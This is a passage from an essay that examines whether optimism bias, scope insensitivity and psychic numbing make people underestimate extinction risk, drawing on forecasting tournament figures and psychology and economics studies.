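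Rounding can't explain the public's answers about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Their median was 10% by 2100, which would mean about 1% by 2030 if the risk were constant, but their median for 2030 was 4%. Together, these answers imply a risk of about 0.5% a year until 2030 and about 0.1% a year after that. Perhaps people judged how threatening nuclear war felt and allowed only a little for the length of time, which would be real neglect of accumulating risk. Or they may have thought the danger was unusually high that year because Russia was at war in Ukraine. Some of the tournament's forecasters argued that the period was exceptionally dangerous, and others replied that this was recency bias. The medians of the specialists (only 13 people) and the superforecasters stayed close to a constant risk.

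Even if neglect made the public's estimates rise too slowly between 2030 and 2100, the 2100 figure isn't necessarily too low, because the 2030 figure may have been too high. The public puts the chance of nuclear extinction at 1% by 2030, which is 50 times the specialists' estimate, and at 2% by 2100, which is nearly four times theirs. If the specialists are right, the public overestimates the danger over both periods, and by a larger factor over the shorter one.

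The superforecasters gave lower estimates than the specialists, but they don't seem to have forgotten that risks accumulate. Their forecast for nuclear extinction is 74 times higher for 2100 than for 2030, although the period is only about ten times as long. For AI extinction the rise is far steeper, from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.38% by 2100, according to figures published by the Forecasting Research Institute. They evidently expected most of the danger to come later in the century. They may have underestimated that danger, but not because they failed to account for how a small yearly risk adds up.

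## Are people optimistic about shared disasters, or only about themselves?

Many people think they are less likely than similar people to fall ill or have an accident. This comparative optimism is the best-known evidence for optimism bias, which Daniel Kahneman called "the most significant of the cognitive biases". But someone can believe she is luckier than her neighbours without believing that a disaster will miss the whole street, and the counter-bias argument depends on people holding something more like the second belief.

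### Luckier than average

Researchers test for unrealistic optimism in groups because they can't check whether a particular student is right to think he will never have a heart attack. Some members of a group can be safer than average, but the group's risks have to average out. For *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of 42 events compared with their classmates'. Overall, they rated their own chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Chance alone would produce an imbalance that large less than once in 1,000 tries.

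That shows the pattern wasn't due to chance, but not how large it was. A 2020 replication of a similar 1984 study by Weinstein found an effect of 0.4 standard deviations on comparative ratings, according to FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, part of a catalogue of replications. This is a moderate bias, and weaker than in the original study.

Weinstein and later researchers found more comparative optimism about events that people thought they could control. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*, citing a review by Marie Helweg-Larsen and James Shepperd, reports that this optimism is weaker when people have already experienced the event or compare themselves with someone close to them. If a sense of control produces much of the optimism, people should feel little of it about an asteroid strike, which they can't control.

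### How unbiased people can look optimistic

Most of these studies use what Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd call the direct method, in which people compare their own risk with the average person's on a single scale, often from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that unbiased people can produce an "optimistic" average on such a scale.

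Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. In their example, 100 people know their own futures. The six who will get the disease circle +3, the top of the scale. The other 94 know they are safer than average and circle only −1. The average is −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism even though everyone answered correctly. The six would have to answer almost +16 to balance the others. With a disease that strikes 1% of people, the average would be −0.96, so equally well-informed people look more optimistic about rarer events.

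Small samples make this worse. If 6% of people will get the disease, a random sample of 25 has about a 21% chance of including none of them, in which case everyone in the sample is right to claim a below-average risk.

A third problem arises when people overestimate how common a disease is. Suppose it strikes 5% of people but everyone thinks it strikes 10%, and that 80% of those who will get it have a family history of it, compared with 20% of those who won't. Starting from 10%, people with a family history should put their own risk at 31%, and people without one at 3%. Since 23% of people have the history, the average estimate of personal risk is about 9%. People seem optimistic because this is less than the 10% they assign to the average person, but it is nearly twice the true average of 5%. People can therefore show comparative optimism while overestimating both the danger in general and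 their own risk.

Rare good events help separate real optimism from these statistical artefacts. An optimist should think she is more likely than others to experience such events, whereas the artefacts would make an unbiased group look pessimistic, because most people won't experience the events. The table shows some ratings that Harris and colleagues collected, taken from a 2017 *Correction* to their paper.

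| Good event | How common participants thought it was | Average rating of own chances against others' |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 72% | +1.28 |
| Liking one's job after university | 53% | +0.65 |
| Having a mentally gifted child | 20% | +0.16 |
| Visiting the Amazon rainforest | 10% | −0.12 |
| Living past 90 | 23% | −0.45 |

People were clearly optimistic about the common events. They were pessimistic about living past 90, and the ratings for the gifted child and the rainforest could have differed from zero by chance. *Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism* reports the same reversal but explains it psychologically. When people compare themselves with others, they think mostly about their own chances. A person who knows she is unlikely to visit the Amazon forgets that everyone else is unlikely to visit it too. Under either explanation, the ratings partly reflect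 how rare an event is rather than how much people want it.

Harris and colleagues also tried a method without these problems. They showed 95 people a grid of hospital beds, some contaminated with an often fatal virus. Half estimated their own chance of ending up in a contaminated bed, and half estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. People judging their own chance gave, if anything, slightly higher estimates. None of the paper's five studies found comparative optimism once the researchers controlled for the artefacts.

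But anyone can roughly count the black squares on a grid, so there is little room for wishful thinking. People may be optimistic only when a question is vague, such as whether they will have heart disease in 40 years. The critics have shown that the usual evidence for comparative optimism is weak, but not that people aren't optimistic.

### Learning more from good news

In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan looked for optimism by studying how people change their minds. Participants estimated their chance of experiencing something bad, such as card fraud, then learned how often it happens to people like them. Later they estimated their own chance again. When the statistic was lower than their first estimate, they moved further towards it than when it was higher.

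If this happened whenever people read about risks, it could keep their estimates too low for years. It would also suit the counter-bias argument better than Weinstein's result does, because it concerns how people respond to evidence and involves no comparison with other people.

Punit Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that the task can make sensible people look biased. Suppose a woman thinks that the average person has a 30% chance of some illness, and that her own chance is 15% because she exercises. She then learns that the average is actually 20%. This is good news, and she should lower her own estimate to about 9%. But the task counts it as bad news because 20% is higher than her own 15%, so when she lowers her estimate, she appears to have ignored a warning.

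Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that the bias remains when researchers classify the news differently or compare people's answers with those of an ideal reasoner. For good events, Shah's group had found that people changed their estimates more when they learned that an event was less likely than they thought, which is the opposite of optimism. Garrett and Sharot attributed this to flaws in those experiments and found optimistic updating for good events in their own. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* later found that its healthy participants, on average, showed optimism about bad events but not about good ones.

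Critics then tested events that people don't care about either way. If people still lower their estimates more than they raise them, the pattern can't come from hope. Burton and colleagues reported this pattern in *Optimism where there is none* (2022), using three preregistered versions of the task with 300 people in total. Garrett and Sharot ran their own version with 100 people and events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and found no difference between upward and downward updates (*There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, 2023).

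Garrett and Sharot argue that Burton's group introduced the asymmetry by changing the response scale and the range of probabilities. They also note that three of four alternative analyses of that group's pooled data show no significant bias. But those three results had p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual threshold, so they are weak evidence that there is no effect. Garrett and Sharot's replication wasn't preregistered either.

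Results from other laboratories are useful because each group tends to find what it has argued for. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, Bojana Kuzmanovic and Lionel Rigoux compared 27 people with an ideal reasoner who had the same information. The ideal reasoner would have changed its estimates slightly more after bad news, but the participants changed theirs more after good news. This is evidence of a real but small bias, since participants' responses to good and bad news differed by about one percentage point on average.

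How people update their beliefs may also depend on whether life feels dangerous at the time. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025) tested 58 people in France outside the pandemic and 65 during it. Those tested outside the pandemic favoured good news, but according to *Positive outlooks*, eLife's summary of the study, the bias disappeared during the pandemic and had returned by June 2022. Defenders of the specialists could fairly point out that people answer surveys about extinction in calm times, when optimism is strongest.

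All these experiments asked people about their own futures, but the chance of human extinction is more like a statistic about the population. Garrett and Sharot, two of the bias's main defenders, had already studied estimates of such statistics in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014). People also seemed to favour good news when they revised their estimates of how often bad events happened to people in general. But differences in their prior beliefs could explain this, whereas the bias about their own risk held up. Garrett and Sharot therefore found no clear sign of the bias in the kind of judgement that most resembles a forecast of extinction.

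### When nobody can be the lucky one

In a disaster that kills 10% of humanity, everyone can imagine being among the 90% who survive. That may make people less willing to prepare, even if they all estimate the chance of the disaster correctly. Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, so a person who thinks she is half as likely as her neighbours to die in a car crash can't consistently think the same about extinction.

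Personal optimism could still affect extinction estimates indirectly. If a 30-year-old is 99% sure that she will live to 70, she can't consistently put the chance of extinction in the next 40 years above 1%. If she is too confident about her own survival and notices the connection, she may lower her estimate of extinction to fit. She could instead become less confident of reaching 70, or never compare the two. Surveying the same people on both questions would show which of these responses is most common.

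Climate change affects everyone, but not equally, so it falls between a private misfortune and extinction. *Someone Else’s Risk*, a meta-analysis by Magnus Bergquist, Isak Sandlund and Pär Bjälkebring, combined 83 results from 70,249 people and found that people generally thought others were in more danger than themselves. The University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* (2026) reports that 81 of the 83 results showed this pattern. The gap was larger when people compared themselves with fellow citizens or with humanity. It was also larger in countries with lower climate risk.

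Much of this may be accurate. A Swede who thinks climate change threatens her less than it threatens the average human is probably right. Bergquist says that the studies don't measure actual risk and so can't show whether people are too optimistic. The comparison also doesn't imply that people think the world is safe, because anyone who believes others are in greater danger must believe there is a danger.

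### Hopeful at home, gloomy about the world

In a survey published in 2009, Robert Gifford and colleagues asked 3,232 people in 18 countries to rate the environment locally, nationally and globally. In 15 of the countries, people thought conditions were better near home than further away, which researchers call spatial optimism. But in 17 of the countries, people expected conditions to get worse at all three levels, and they were no more hopeful about the future of their own area than about the world's.

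This result counts against the counter-bias argument, which assumes that people are too hopeful about everyone's future, but doesn't refute it. Someone can expect dirtier rivers and fewer forests every decade and still find a sudden end to civilisation unthinkable. Expecting decline also doesn't prove pessimism if decline is likely, and the survey had no question about the chance of any particular catastrophe.

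*Spatial Optimism in Individuals' Future Thinking About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Öner, Szpunar and colleagues, 2025) also reviews studies in which people tend to see their personal futures positively, but can often think of worries about their country's future more easily than things to look forward to. If worries come to mind more easily, availability should raise people's estimates of how likely national and global disasters are.

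Öner and colleagues also surveyed 3,356 people in 15 countries between April and June 2020. They asked respondents what percentage of the world's population and of their own country's population the coronavirus would infect. The table groups the countries by their death rates at the time.

| Death rate in respondent's country | Expected infections, world | Expected infections, own country |
|---|---|---|
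| Low | 31% | 20% |
| Medium | 45% | 42% |
| High | 44% | 43% |

People were more hopeful about their own country than about the world mainly where they had reason to be. New Zealanders, whose country had few deaths, expected the virus to infect 38% of the world's population but only 15% of New Zealand's. Americans expected a slightly higher infection rate at home (42%) than worldwide (38%). Many respondents were students or were recruited through social media, so these averages may not match national opinion.

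The estimates for the world are more relevant to extinction, and the people who gave them don't seem to have expected life to go on as normal. Their estimates were probably still too low, since the virus seems to have later infected most of humanity. But optimism needn't be the reason, because few people in the spring of 2020 could have predicted the later variants.

### Judging a pandemic from inside it

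Some surveys asked people about both their own risk and everyone's. Globig, Blain and Sharot (2022), in *Perceptions of personal and public risk*, questioned 1,145 Americans in the last week of March 2020. While 36% thought they were less likely to catch Covid-19 than others of their age and gender, and 19% thought they were more likely, 90% placed the danger to the health of the human population in the upper half of the scale. The questions measured different things, since the first was about infection and the second about danger, but thinking themselves relatively safe evidently didn't stop people from seeing a serious threat to everyone.

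One result from the same survey favours the counter-bias argument. People who felt more in control of their lives tended to see less danger both to themselves and to the population. Globig and colleagues suggest that such people may think others have control over their lives too. By extension, someone who feels capable and secure may assume that governments and scientists will deal with any threat to humanity. The survey can't show whether these people were too calm or the others were too worried.

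*Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kuper-Smith, Doppelhofer and colleagues, 2021) followed 432 people in Germany, the UK and the US from March to May 2020. People rated their own chance of infection lower than that of someone similar when asked about each separately. But they didn't think they were any less likely to develop severe symptoms if infected. This fits the idea that optimism depends on control, since people may be able to prevent an infection by washing their hands but can't choose how severe it will be.

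The same people weren't complacent about their own risk in absolute terms. Averaged over periods from two weeks to a lifetime, they put their own chance of infection at 49% in March, 46% in April and 35% in May. A researcher who looked only at the difference between their estimates for themselves and for others would have called them optimists and missed how high they thought their own risk was.

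People also greatly overestimated how deadly the disease was. *Know your epidemic, know your response* reports that in mid-March 2020, Americans on average gave themselves a 14% chance of dying if infected, more than ten times common estimates. Their answers varied widely, and 24% put the chance at zero. *Association of COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions With Household Isolation in the United States* describes later surveys that compared beliefs with records.

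| What Americans estimated | Average estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Covid-19 deaths that were of people under 55 | 43% | 7% |
| Share of Covid-19 hospital patients who were under 55 | 46% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who needed hospital treatment | 34% | 12% |
| Share of hospital patients who died | 25% | 12% |

These overestimates continued after the emergency ended. *COVID-19 risk perceptions after the end of the public health emergency* found that many people in August 2023 put their chance of infection far above 2.7%, the study's estimate for the following month.

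Some of this excess comes from the way people use percentages. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people in the UK often put the risk of death for an infected person with no risk factors at 5–20%. Several participants' comments suggested that they thought of an "average" risk as the middle of the scale, or 50%. People who overestimate the risk in a pandemic may therefore be less frightened than their answers imply. Surveys about extinction have the same problem with percentages.

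A pandemic that dominates the news is also very different from one that hasn't started. These surveys show that people can overestimate a shared danger while it is happening. To learn whether people had underestimated it beforehand, researchers would have needed to ask them in 2019 how likely a pandemic on that scale was.

### What would show that optimism lowers extinction estimates?

Evidence of optimism about shared disasters would have to show that people think a disaster less likely because it would be terrible. The simplest test is to keep the true probability the same, make only the outcome worse, and see whether estimates fall. Finding that cheerful people give lower estimates than gloomy ones isn't enough, because the gloomy ones may be mistaken.

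Harris and colleagues came close to doing this. They showed 389 Americans a map of underground watercourses and told them that a container would land at a random spot in the area shown. Some read that the container held poison that would kill thousands of people in their city if it landed near the water. Others read that the contents would only make the water taste slightly different. The study also included a dice game with either a bad or a neutral outcome. Across the two scenarios, people rated the outcome as more likely when it was bad, and it made no clear difference whether it would affect them or someone else.

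The counter-bias argument requires the opposite result, but the experiment has limits. The disaster was imaginary, it killed thousands rather than billions, and people could judge its probability from a map. Optimism about extinction might work by affecting which arguments people find convincing, and this experiment gave them no arguments to assess.

An updating experiment could test that. Researchers would ask people for the chance of extinction, then show some of them a higher estimate and others a lower one. Both estimates would come from equally credible sources and be equally far from the person's own in log-odds. A comparison group would do the same for a neutral event with a similar probability, to rule out a general habit of moving downwards. If people moved further towards the lower estimate than the higher one, and only for extinction, optimism would be a good explanation. No published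 study seems to have done this, or to have shown in any other way that optimism lowers extinction estimates.

The bias would also have to be strong. Suppose an outsider hears the specialists' estimate of 6% and the superforecasters' estimate of 1% equally often, and each time moves her own estimate a little towards the one she hears. If she were unbiased, she would settle at about 2.5%, which is halfway between them in log-odds. If she moved 1.5 times as far towards the reassuring estimate as towards the alarming one, she would settle at about 2.1%. To end up near 1%, she would have to ignore the specialists almost completely.

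## Do people pay more to prevent larger losses?

Scope neglect, which is on Yudkowsky's list, is a weak response to the size of a harm. Economists call it scope insensitivity. If people respond to extinction this way, they may spend hardly more to prevent it than to prevent a bad flood, however likely they think extinction is.

Most of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, a survey method economists use to value things nobody sells, such as a clean river or the survival of a rare species. Interviewers describe a programme and ask respondents the most they would pay for it, or whether they would pay a particular sum. Economists then multiply the average amount by the number of households to estimate what the programme is worth to the public.

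The method became controversial after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in March 1989. A court could have used such a survey to make Exxon pay for the distress of people who would never see the Alaskan coast.

A scope test checks these surveys by asking separate groups to value different amounts of the same thing. If the groups offered more aren't willing to pay more, something is wrong with the survey or the respondents. Critics put less trust in tests that ask one person about several amounts, because someone who has just priced a small programme knows she should price a large one higher.

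### Birds and rescue equipment

Exxon hired Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues at the Research Triangle Institute to study contingent valuation. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), they asked shoppers at two malls how much they would pay to have open ponds of waste oil covered so that migratory waterfowl would not die in them. They varied the number of birds that the covers would save.

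| Birds saved | Share of the population, as described to respondents | Respondents | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

On average, people offered 10% more to save 100 times as many birds, a difference that could have been due to chance. They offered 4 cents a bird for the smallest programme and about 0.04 cents a bird for the largest.

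The study could have missed a modest increase. Individual answers ranged from $0 to $1,550, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed at least twice as many respondents for the differences they saw to be statistically significant. They also discarded 350 of 1,205 questionnaires, mostly because people gave no number or objected to the question. Shoppers who paid more attention to the percentages ("less than 1%" and "about 2%") than to the bird counts could also have thought that the largest programme was only a few times bigger than the next one. But these problems are unlikely to have hidden anything near a hundredfold increase.

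Kahneman and Knetsch reported the other famous result in *Valuing public goods* (1992). They telephoned three groups and asked each about a different good: environmental services, disaster preparedness, or rescue equipment and personnel. Each good was meant to include the next. The first two groups then said how much of their total should go to the smaller goods.

| What the group valued first | Respondents | Mean payment | Amount of it for rescue equipment and personnel |
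|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | 66 | $136 | $14 |
| Disaster preparedness | 78 | $152 | $75 |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | 74 | $123 | $123 |

People offered about as much for a part as for the whole. They offered either $123 or $14 for the same rescue equipment, depending on what the interviewer had mentioned first.

The economist Richard Carson thinks critics give these figures too much weight. He points out in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that people who heard "environmental services" had little reason to think of ambulances and disaster drills. The drop from $123 to $14 needn't be irrational, since a household that has already paid for other things has less money left. And the median payment did fall, from $50 for disaster preparedness to $25 for rescue equipment alone.

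Carson also checked an older example that textbooks repeat, in which Toronto residents would supposedly pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in the small Muskoka area. He read the amounts off Kahneman's original graph and found that people had offered about 50% more for the whole province.

### Why payments might stay flat

People who hear about dying waterfowl may picture one bird soaked in oil and decide how much they would pay based on how that image makes them feel, so the number of birds hardly affects their answer. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* gives this some indirect support. Across 16 threats to health or the environment, the average amount people said they would pay closely followed ratings of how important each threat was. People may therefore have been expressing an attitude in dollars, as they would on a scale from one to seven.

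Kahneman and Knetsch preferred a different explanation, that people are buying moral satisfaction. On this view, a donor feels good about helping birds, but no better about helping ten times as many. However, *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reported 11 experiments whose results generally didn't fit this explanation, or the idea that people have a fixed budget for good causes.

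Some respondents don't believe the larger programme would work. Carson describes a survey in which people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because saving every farm sounded implausible. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, found signs of the same problem in a survey on preventing oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. People offered an average of 1,869 kroner to prevent a very large spill and 1,086 to prevent a small one, and these were the only two sizes for which offers differed reliably. Offers followed the size of the spill more closely once the researchers allowed for how likely each person thought the programme was to succeed.

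People may also have good reason to value each extra unit less. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study of giant panda habitat in which people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for another hectare beyond 200. That makes sense if people believe a few pandas are enough for the species to survive.

It's harder to defend the same attitude to human deaths, because someone would have to say that the second billion people matter less than the first. It's easier to defend a low offer that comes from doubt that the programme would work. A voter may think that a government can make a dangerous road safer but doesn't know how to prevent a war between nuclear powers. She might then offer little to prevent a nuclear war even if she thinks one is quite likely.

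### How large a response is enough?

Carson accepts that some surveys fail the scope test, but he blames their design. He lists more than 30 studies since 1984 in which separate groups paid significantly more for a larger amount of something, including 19 about things that people value largely without using them. He found only a handful of clear failures, which tended to have small samples, vague descriptions, or interviews by telephone or in shopping malls.

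His count is generous, because a study needs only one significant difference to be included. It also includes two studies whose researchers had reached the opposite conclusion before he and a colleague reanalysed their data. In one of these, David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. The average offers were $84, $62 and $122 for the three numbers of birds. Without the six largest offers, the averages rose with the number of birds, from $38 to $45 to $61.

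Carson's tally doesn't mean that a new survey will probably pass, either. Lopes and Kipperberg found only three earlier oil-spill surveys that had compared separate groups, including one by Desvousges's team, and only one of the three passed. Both sides also had a stake in the original dispute. Exxon paid for the bird study, and Carson had worked on the State of Alaska's valuation of the damage from the Exxon Valdez.

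Comparing what people say with what they do gives better evidence for the method. Carson and colleagues collected 616 comparisons between survey answers and values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to visit a lake, and found a correlation of at least 0.83. People are evidently sensitive to scope when they value things they know from experience. No similar check exists for extinction, because people's travel and shopping can't show what they would pay to avoid it.

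The test isn't very demanding, since it requires only that people pay reliably more, even if the increase is tiny. After the Alaskan spill, an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had asked for an adequate response, which it later explained was different from a statistically significant one. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) argued in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* that only three studies were designed so that anyone could judge whether the response was large enough. They also criticised the response in a 2009 survey as too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), who ran that survey, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misread it.

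Economists often measure the response by its elasticity, the percentage by which payments rise when the amount protected rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means people pay twice as much for twice as many birds, and 0 means they pay the same. The average payments in the original bird study imply an elasticity of about 0.02, and Schkade and Payne's trimmed averages imply about 0.1. In another study that Carson reanalysed, people offered $29 to protect one wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57, which together covered about ten times as much land. That is an elasticity of about 0.44. Lopes and Kipperberg report that some economists accept any elasticity reliably above zero, while others have proposed a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5.

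These thresholds are very lenient when applied to catastrophes. Suppose someone would pay $100 to prevent a disaster that would kill 8 million people. Extinction would kill about 1,000 times as many.

| Elasticity | What he would pay to prevent extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | $115 |
| 0.2 | $398 |
| 0.5 | $3,162 |
| 1 | $100,000 |

An elasticity of 0.2 would meet one of the proposed standards, but it means he would pay only four times as much to save 1,000 times as many lives. Paying in proportion would take $100,000, which few households could find, however much he cared about the extra lives. Personal payments are therefore a poor measure of how bad people think extinction would be. It would be better to ask him how to divide a fixed public budget between the two disasters, because his own income wouldn't limit the answer.

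When people offer the same amount to prevent small and large losses, we also can't tell from that alone which offer is wrong. If each of the roughly 90 million American households of the time had paid the average in the bird study, the smallest programme, for 2,000 birds, would have raised $7.2 billion, or $3.6 million per bird. The largest, for 200,000 birds, would have raised about $40,000 per bird. It's more plausible that people offered too much for the smallest programme than too little for the largest. Someone who would pay the same to prevent a local flood and a global catastrophe may likewise be offering too much to prevent the flood.

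### Small reductions in risk

Most measures against extinction would at best slightly reduce its probability, so it also matters whether people pay more for a larger reduction in risk. Economists can say more precisely in this case how much more they should pay. A woman who pays $50 to reduce her risk of death this year by 1 in 100,000 should pay about $500 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, because the larger reduction is worth ten of the smaller ones to her and she can pay $500 without giving up necessities.

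In surveys, the amount people offer to pay rises far less than in proportion to the risk reduction. *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), the proceedings of a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop, describes an air bag survey by James Hammitt and John Graham. People offered only 23% more for a risk reduction of 10 in 10,000 than for one of 5 in 10,000, when they should have offered about twice as much. When the risks were higher, they offered 6% more for a reduction of 15 in 10,000 than for one of 10 in 10,000, instead of 50% more. In an earlier British survey about the safety of a bus trip, people offered about the same for a reduction of 7 in 100,000 as for one of 1 in 100,000.

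If each doubling of the reduction raises the payment by 23%, a reduction ten times as large only about doubles the payment, so the woman would offer $100 instead of $500. Suppose all 100,000 residents of her town answer as she does.

| Reduction in each person's risk | Lives saved | Payment per person | Total | Payment per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $50 | $5 million | $5 million |
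| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $100 | $10 million | $1 million |

If a respondent offers $50 to reduce her risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and $100 to reduce it by 10 in 100,000, a council that used the second question would value its residents' lives at a fifth of what it would have found with the first. An economist who assumed that payments were proportional to the reduction in risk could also wrongly conclude that she thinks the larger programme reduces her risk by only 2 in 100,000. She may have believed the survey, which told her that the reduction was 10 in 100,000.

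In Hammitt and Graham's survey, 32% of respondents didn't know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. Phaedra Corso joined them for a new survey, about a side-impact air bag, to test whether pictures would help people understand such risks. The air bag would cut the yearly risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000, from 2.5 in one version of the survey and 2.0 in the other, so the first reduction was twice the second. Most people received one of three visual aids by post before the interview. Two were scales that compared the risk with others, such as dying in a fire, and the third was a sheet of 25,000 dots, on which five dots represented a risk of 2 in 10,000. The table shows preliminary results from the EPA workshop for 1,104 people.

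| Visual aid | Payment for the larger reduction, as a multiple of the payment for the smaller |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| Linear scale | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic scale | 1.65 |
| 25,000 dots | 1.92 |
| If payments were proportional | 2.00 |

Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) found that people shown any of three visual aids (dots, a logarithmic scale or a linear scale) offered more for the larger reduction in risk, while people without an aid didn't reliably do so. The amounts were consistent with paying in proportion to the reduction for the dots and the logarithmic scale, but not for the linear scale. But in a survey about cardiac arrest, people who saw dots offered less for the larger reduction. Corso and colleagues also tested only a twofold difference. An aid that helps people see that 1 in 10,000 is twice as large as 1 in 20,000 may not help much when they compare a thousand deaths with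 a billion.

Still, the improvement suggests that people pay too little extra for larger reductions partly because they can't grasp the numbers. The same difficulty probably helps to explain why people's estimates of extinction risk change so much with the form of the question. Someone who can't tell which of two small risks is larger when shown both will struggle to estimate one herself. But that would make her estimates erratic, and they could be too high as easily as too low.

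### Does insensitivity to size lower probability estimates?

None of these studies shows that people underestimate the chance of a disaster. The questionnaires stated how many birds the covers would save and how far the air bag would reduce the risk, so respondents didn't have to estimate either. If they made a mistake, it was in how much they were willing to give up, which may help explain why the public ranks extinction below healthcare.

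The two errors could still be linked if people judge both how much to pay and how likely a disaster is by how it makes them feel. In Yudkowsky's example, business students bound for Thailand offered more to insure one flight than the whole trip, perhaps because an attack on a plane seemed both more likely and more frightening. But the students stated only what they would pay, not how likely they thought an attack was. People's payments can also easily be out of line with their probability estimates, as they were in the insurance experiment by Schade and colleagues.

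Even if such a link exists, it would probably raise estimates of extinction. A disaster that kills everyone is less likely than one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Someone who judged both by the same feeling of dread would give them similar probabilities, so her estimate for extinction would be too high relative to her estimate for the smaller disaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 estimates for nuclear war by 2100 show something like this pattern. The public's median estimate for a nuclear war that kills more than 10% of humanity was five times its median estimate for extinction, compared with about 15 times for the nuclear specialists and 54 times for the superforecasters. The groups' estimates differed far less for the smaller catastrophe than for extinction, though rounding may explain part of the gap.

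## Why do mass deaths move people less than a single death?

People may offer little more money to prevent a large loss than a small one because they feel little more about it. Psychologists describe two ways this could happen. In psychic numbing, each further death adds less feeling than the one before, but total feeling keeps rising, so people still care more about a pandemic than about a bus crash. In compassion collapse, total feeling falls as the number of victims grows, so people feel less for eight victims than for one and may care less about the pandemic than about the crash. "Compassion fade" is a broader term that covers both a fall in total feeling and a fall in feeling per victim.

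### Each death counts for less

The usual formula for numbing comes from research on the senses. In some experiments, a light four times as intense as another looks only twice as bright. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, suggested that feelings about deaths grow similarly. If N people die, the strength of feeling is N^a, where a is less than 1. The exponent a plays the same role as the elasticity that economists calculate from payments. The table compares two illustrative values of a with counting every death equally.

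| Deaths | Every death counts equally (a = 1) | a = 0.5 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 16 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 89,000 | 96 |

If feeling grows with the square root of the number of deaths (a = 0.5), the millionth death adds about one two-thousandth as much feeling as the first. Extinction would feel about 89 times as bad as a disaster that killed a million people, although it would kill 8,000 times as many.

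Numbing should also make people gamble with lives. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked 559 American students to choose between two responses to a leaking chemical train. Plan A had equal chances of 60 or 40 deaths. Plan B had equal chances of 150 deaths or none. Plan B kills 75 people on average and plan A kills 50, but about half the students chose plan B. The formula can explain this. If a is 0.5, plan A scores 7.0 on average and plan B scores 6.1, so plan B feels less bad.

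For other students, plan B's better outcome was the death of one engineer, whom the researchers named and showed in a photograph. Only 34% then chose it. Its score rises only to 6.6, still below plan A's 7.0, so numbing doesn't explain why so many fewer students chose plan B. The experiment put an identifiable person at risk and also removed the chance that nobody would die, and either change may have made plan B less appealing.

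### Saving the same number of lives from a larger crisis

The classic experiments on numbing kept the number of lives saved the same and varied how many were at risk. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that people thought an intervention more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. In one experiment, aid would save 4,500 lives in a Rwandan refugee camp, and people valued the aid more if the camp held 11,000 refugees than if it held 250,000.

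Numbing predicts this. Suppose a is 0.5 and everyone in the camp would die without help. Saving 4,500 of 11,000 people then lowers the score by 24, from 105 to 81, while saving 4,500 of 250,000 lowers it by 4.5, from 500 to 495.5.

In another of their experiments, people decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. By that standard, an institute would deserve the grant for saving 10,000 people from the rarer disease but not for saving 50,000 from the more common one.

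The refugee-camp result has not held up well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two of the original experiments in *Numbing or sensitization*. According to *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, three attempts at the first experiment found the opposite effect, which the researchers called sensitization. FORRT classes the overall replication as mixed.

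People may also respond to proportions for reasons unrelated to numbness. Slovic describes an experiment in which students supported an airport safety measure more strongly when told it would save 98% of 150 lives than when told it would save 150 lives. The first figure is three fewer people, but 98% is obviously close to perfect, while 150 is hard to judge without a comparison. If people judge by proportions, extinction should stand out from other disasters, because preventing it would save 100% of humanity.

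### From charity appeals to genocide

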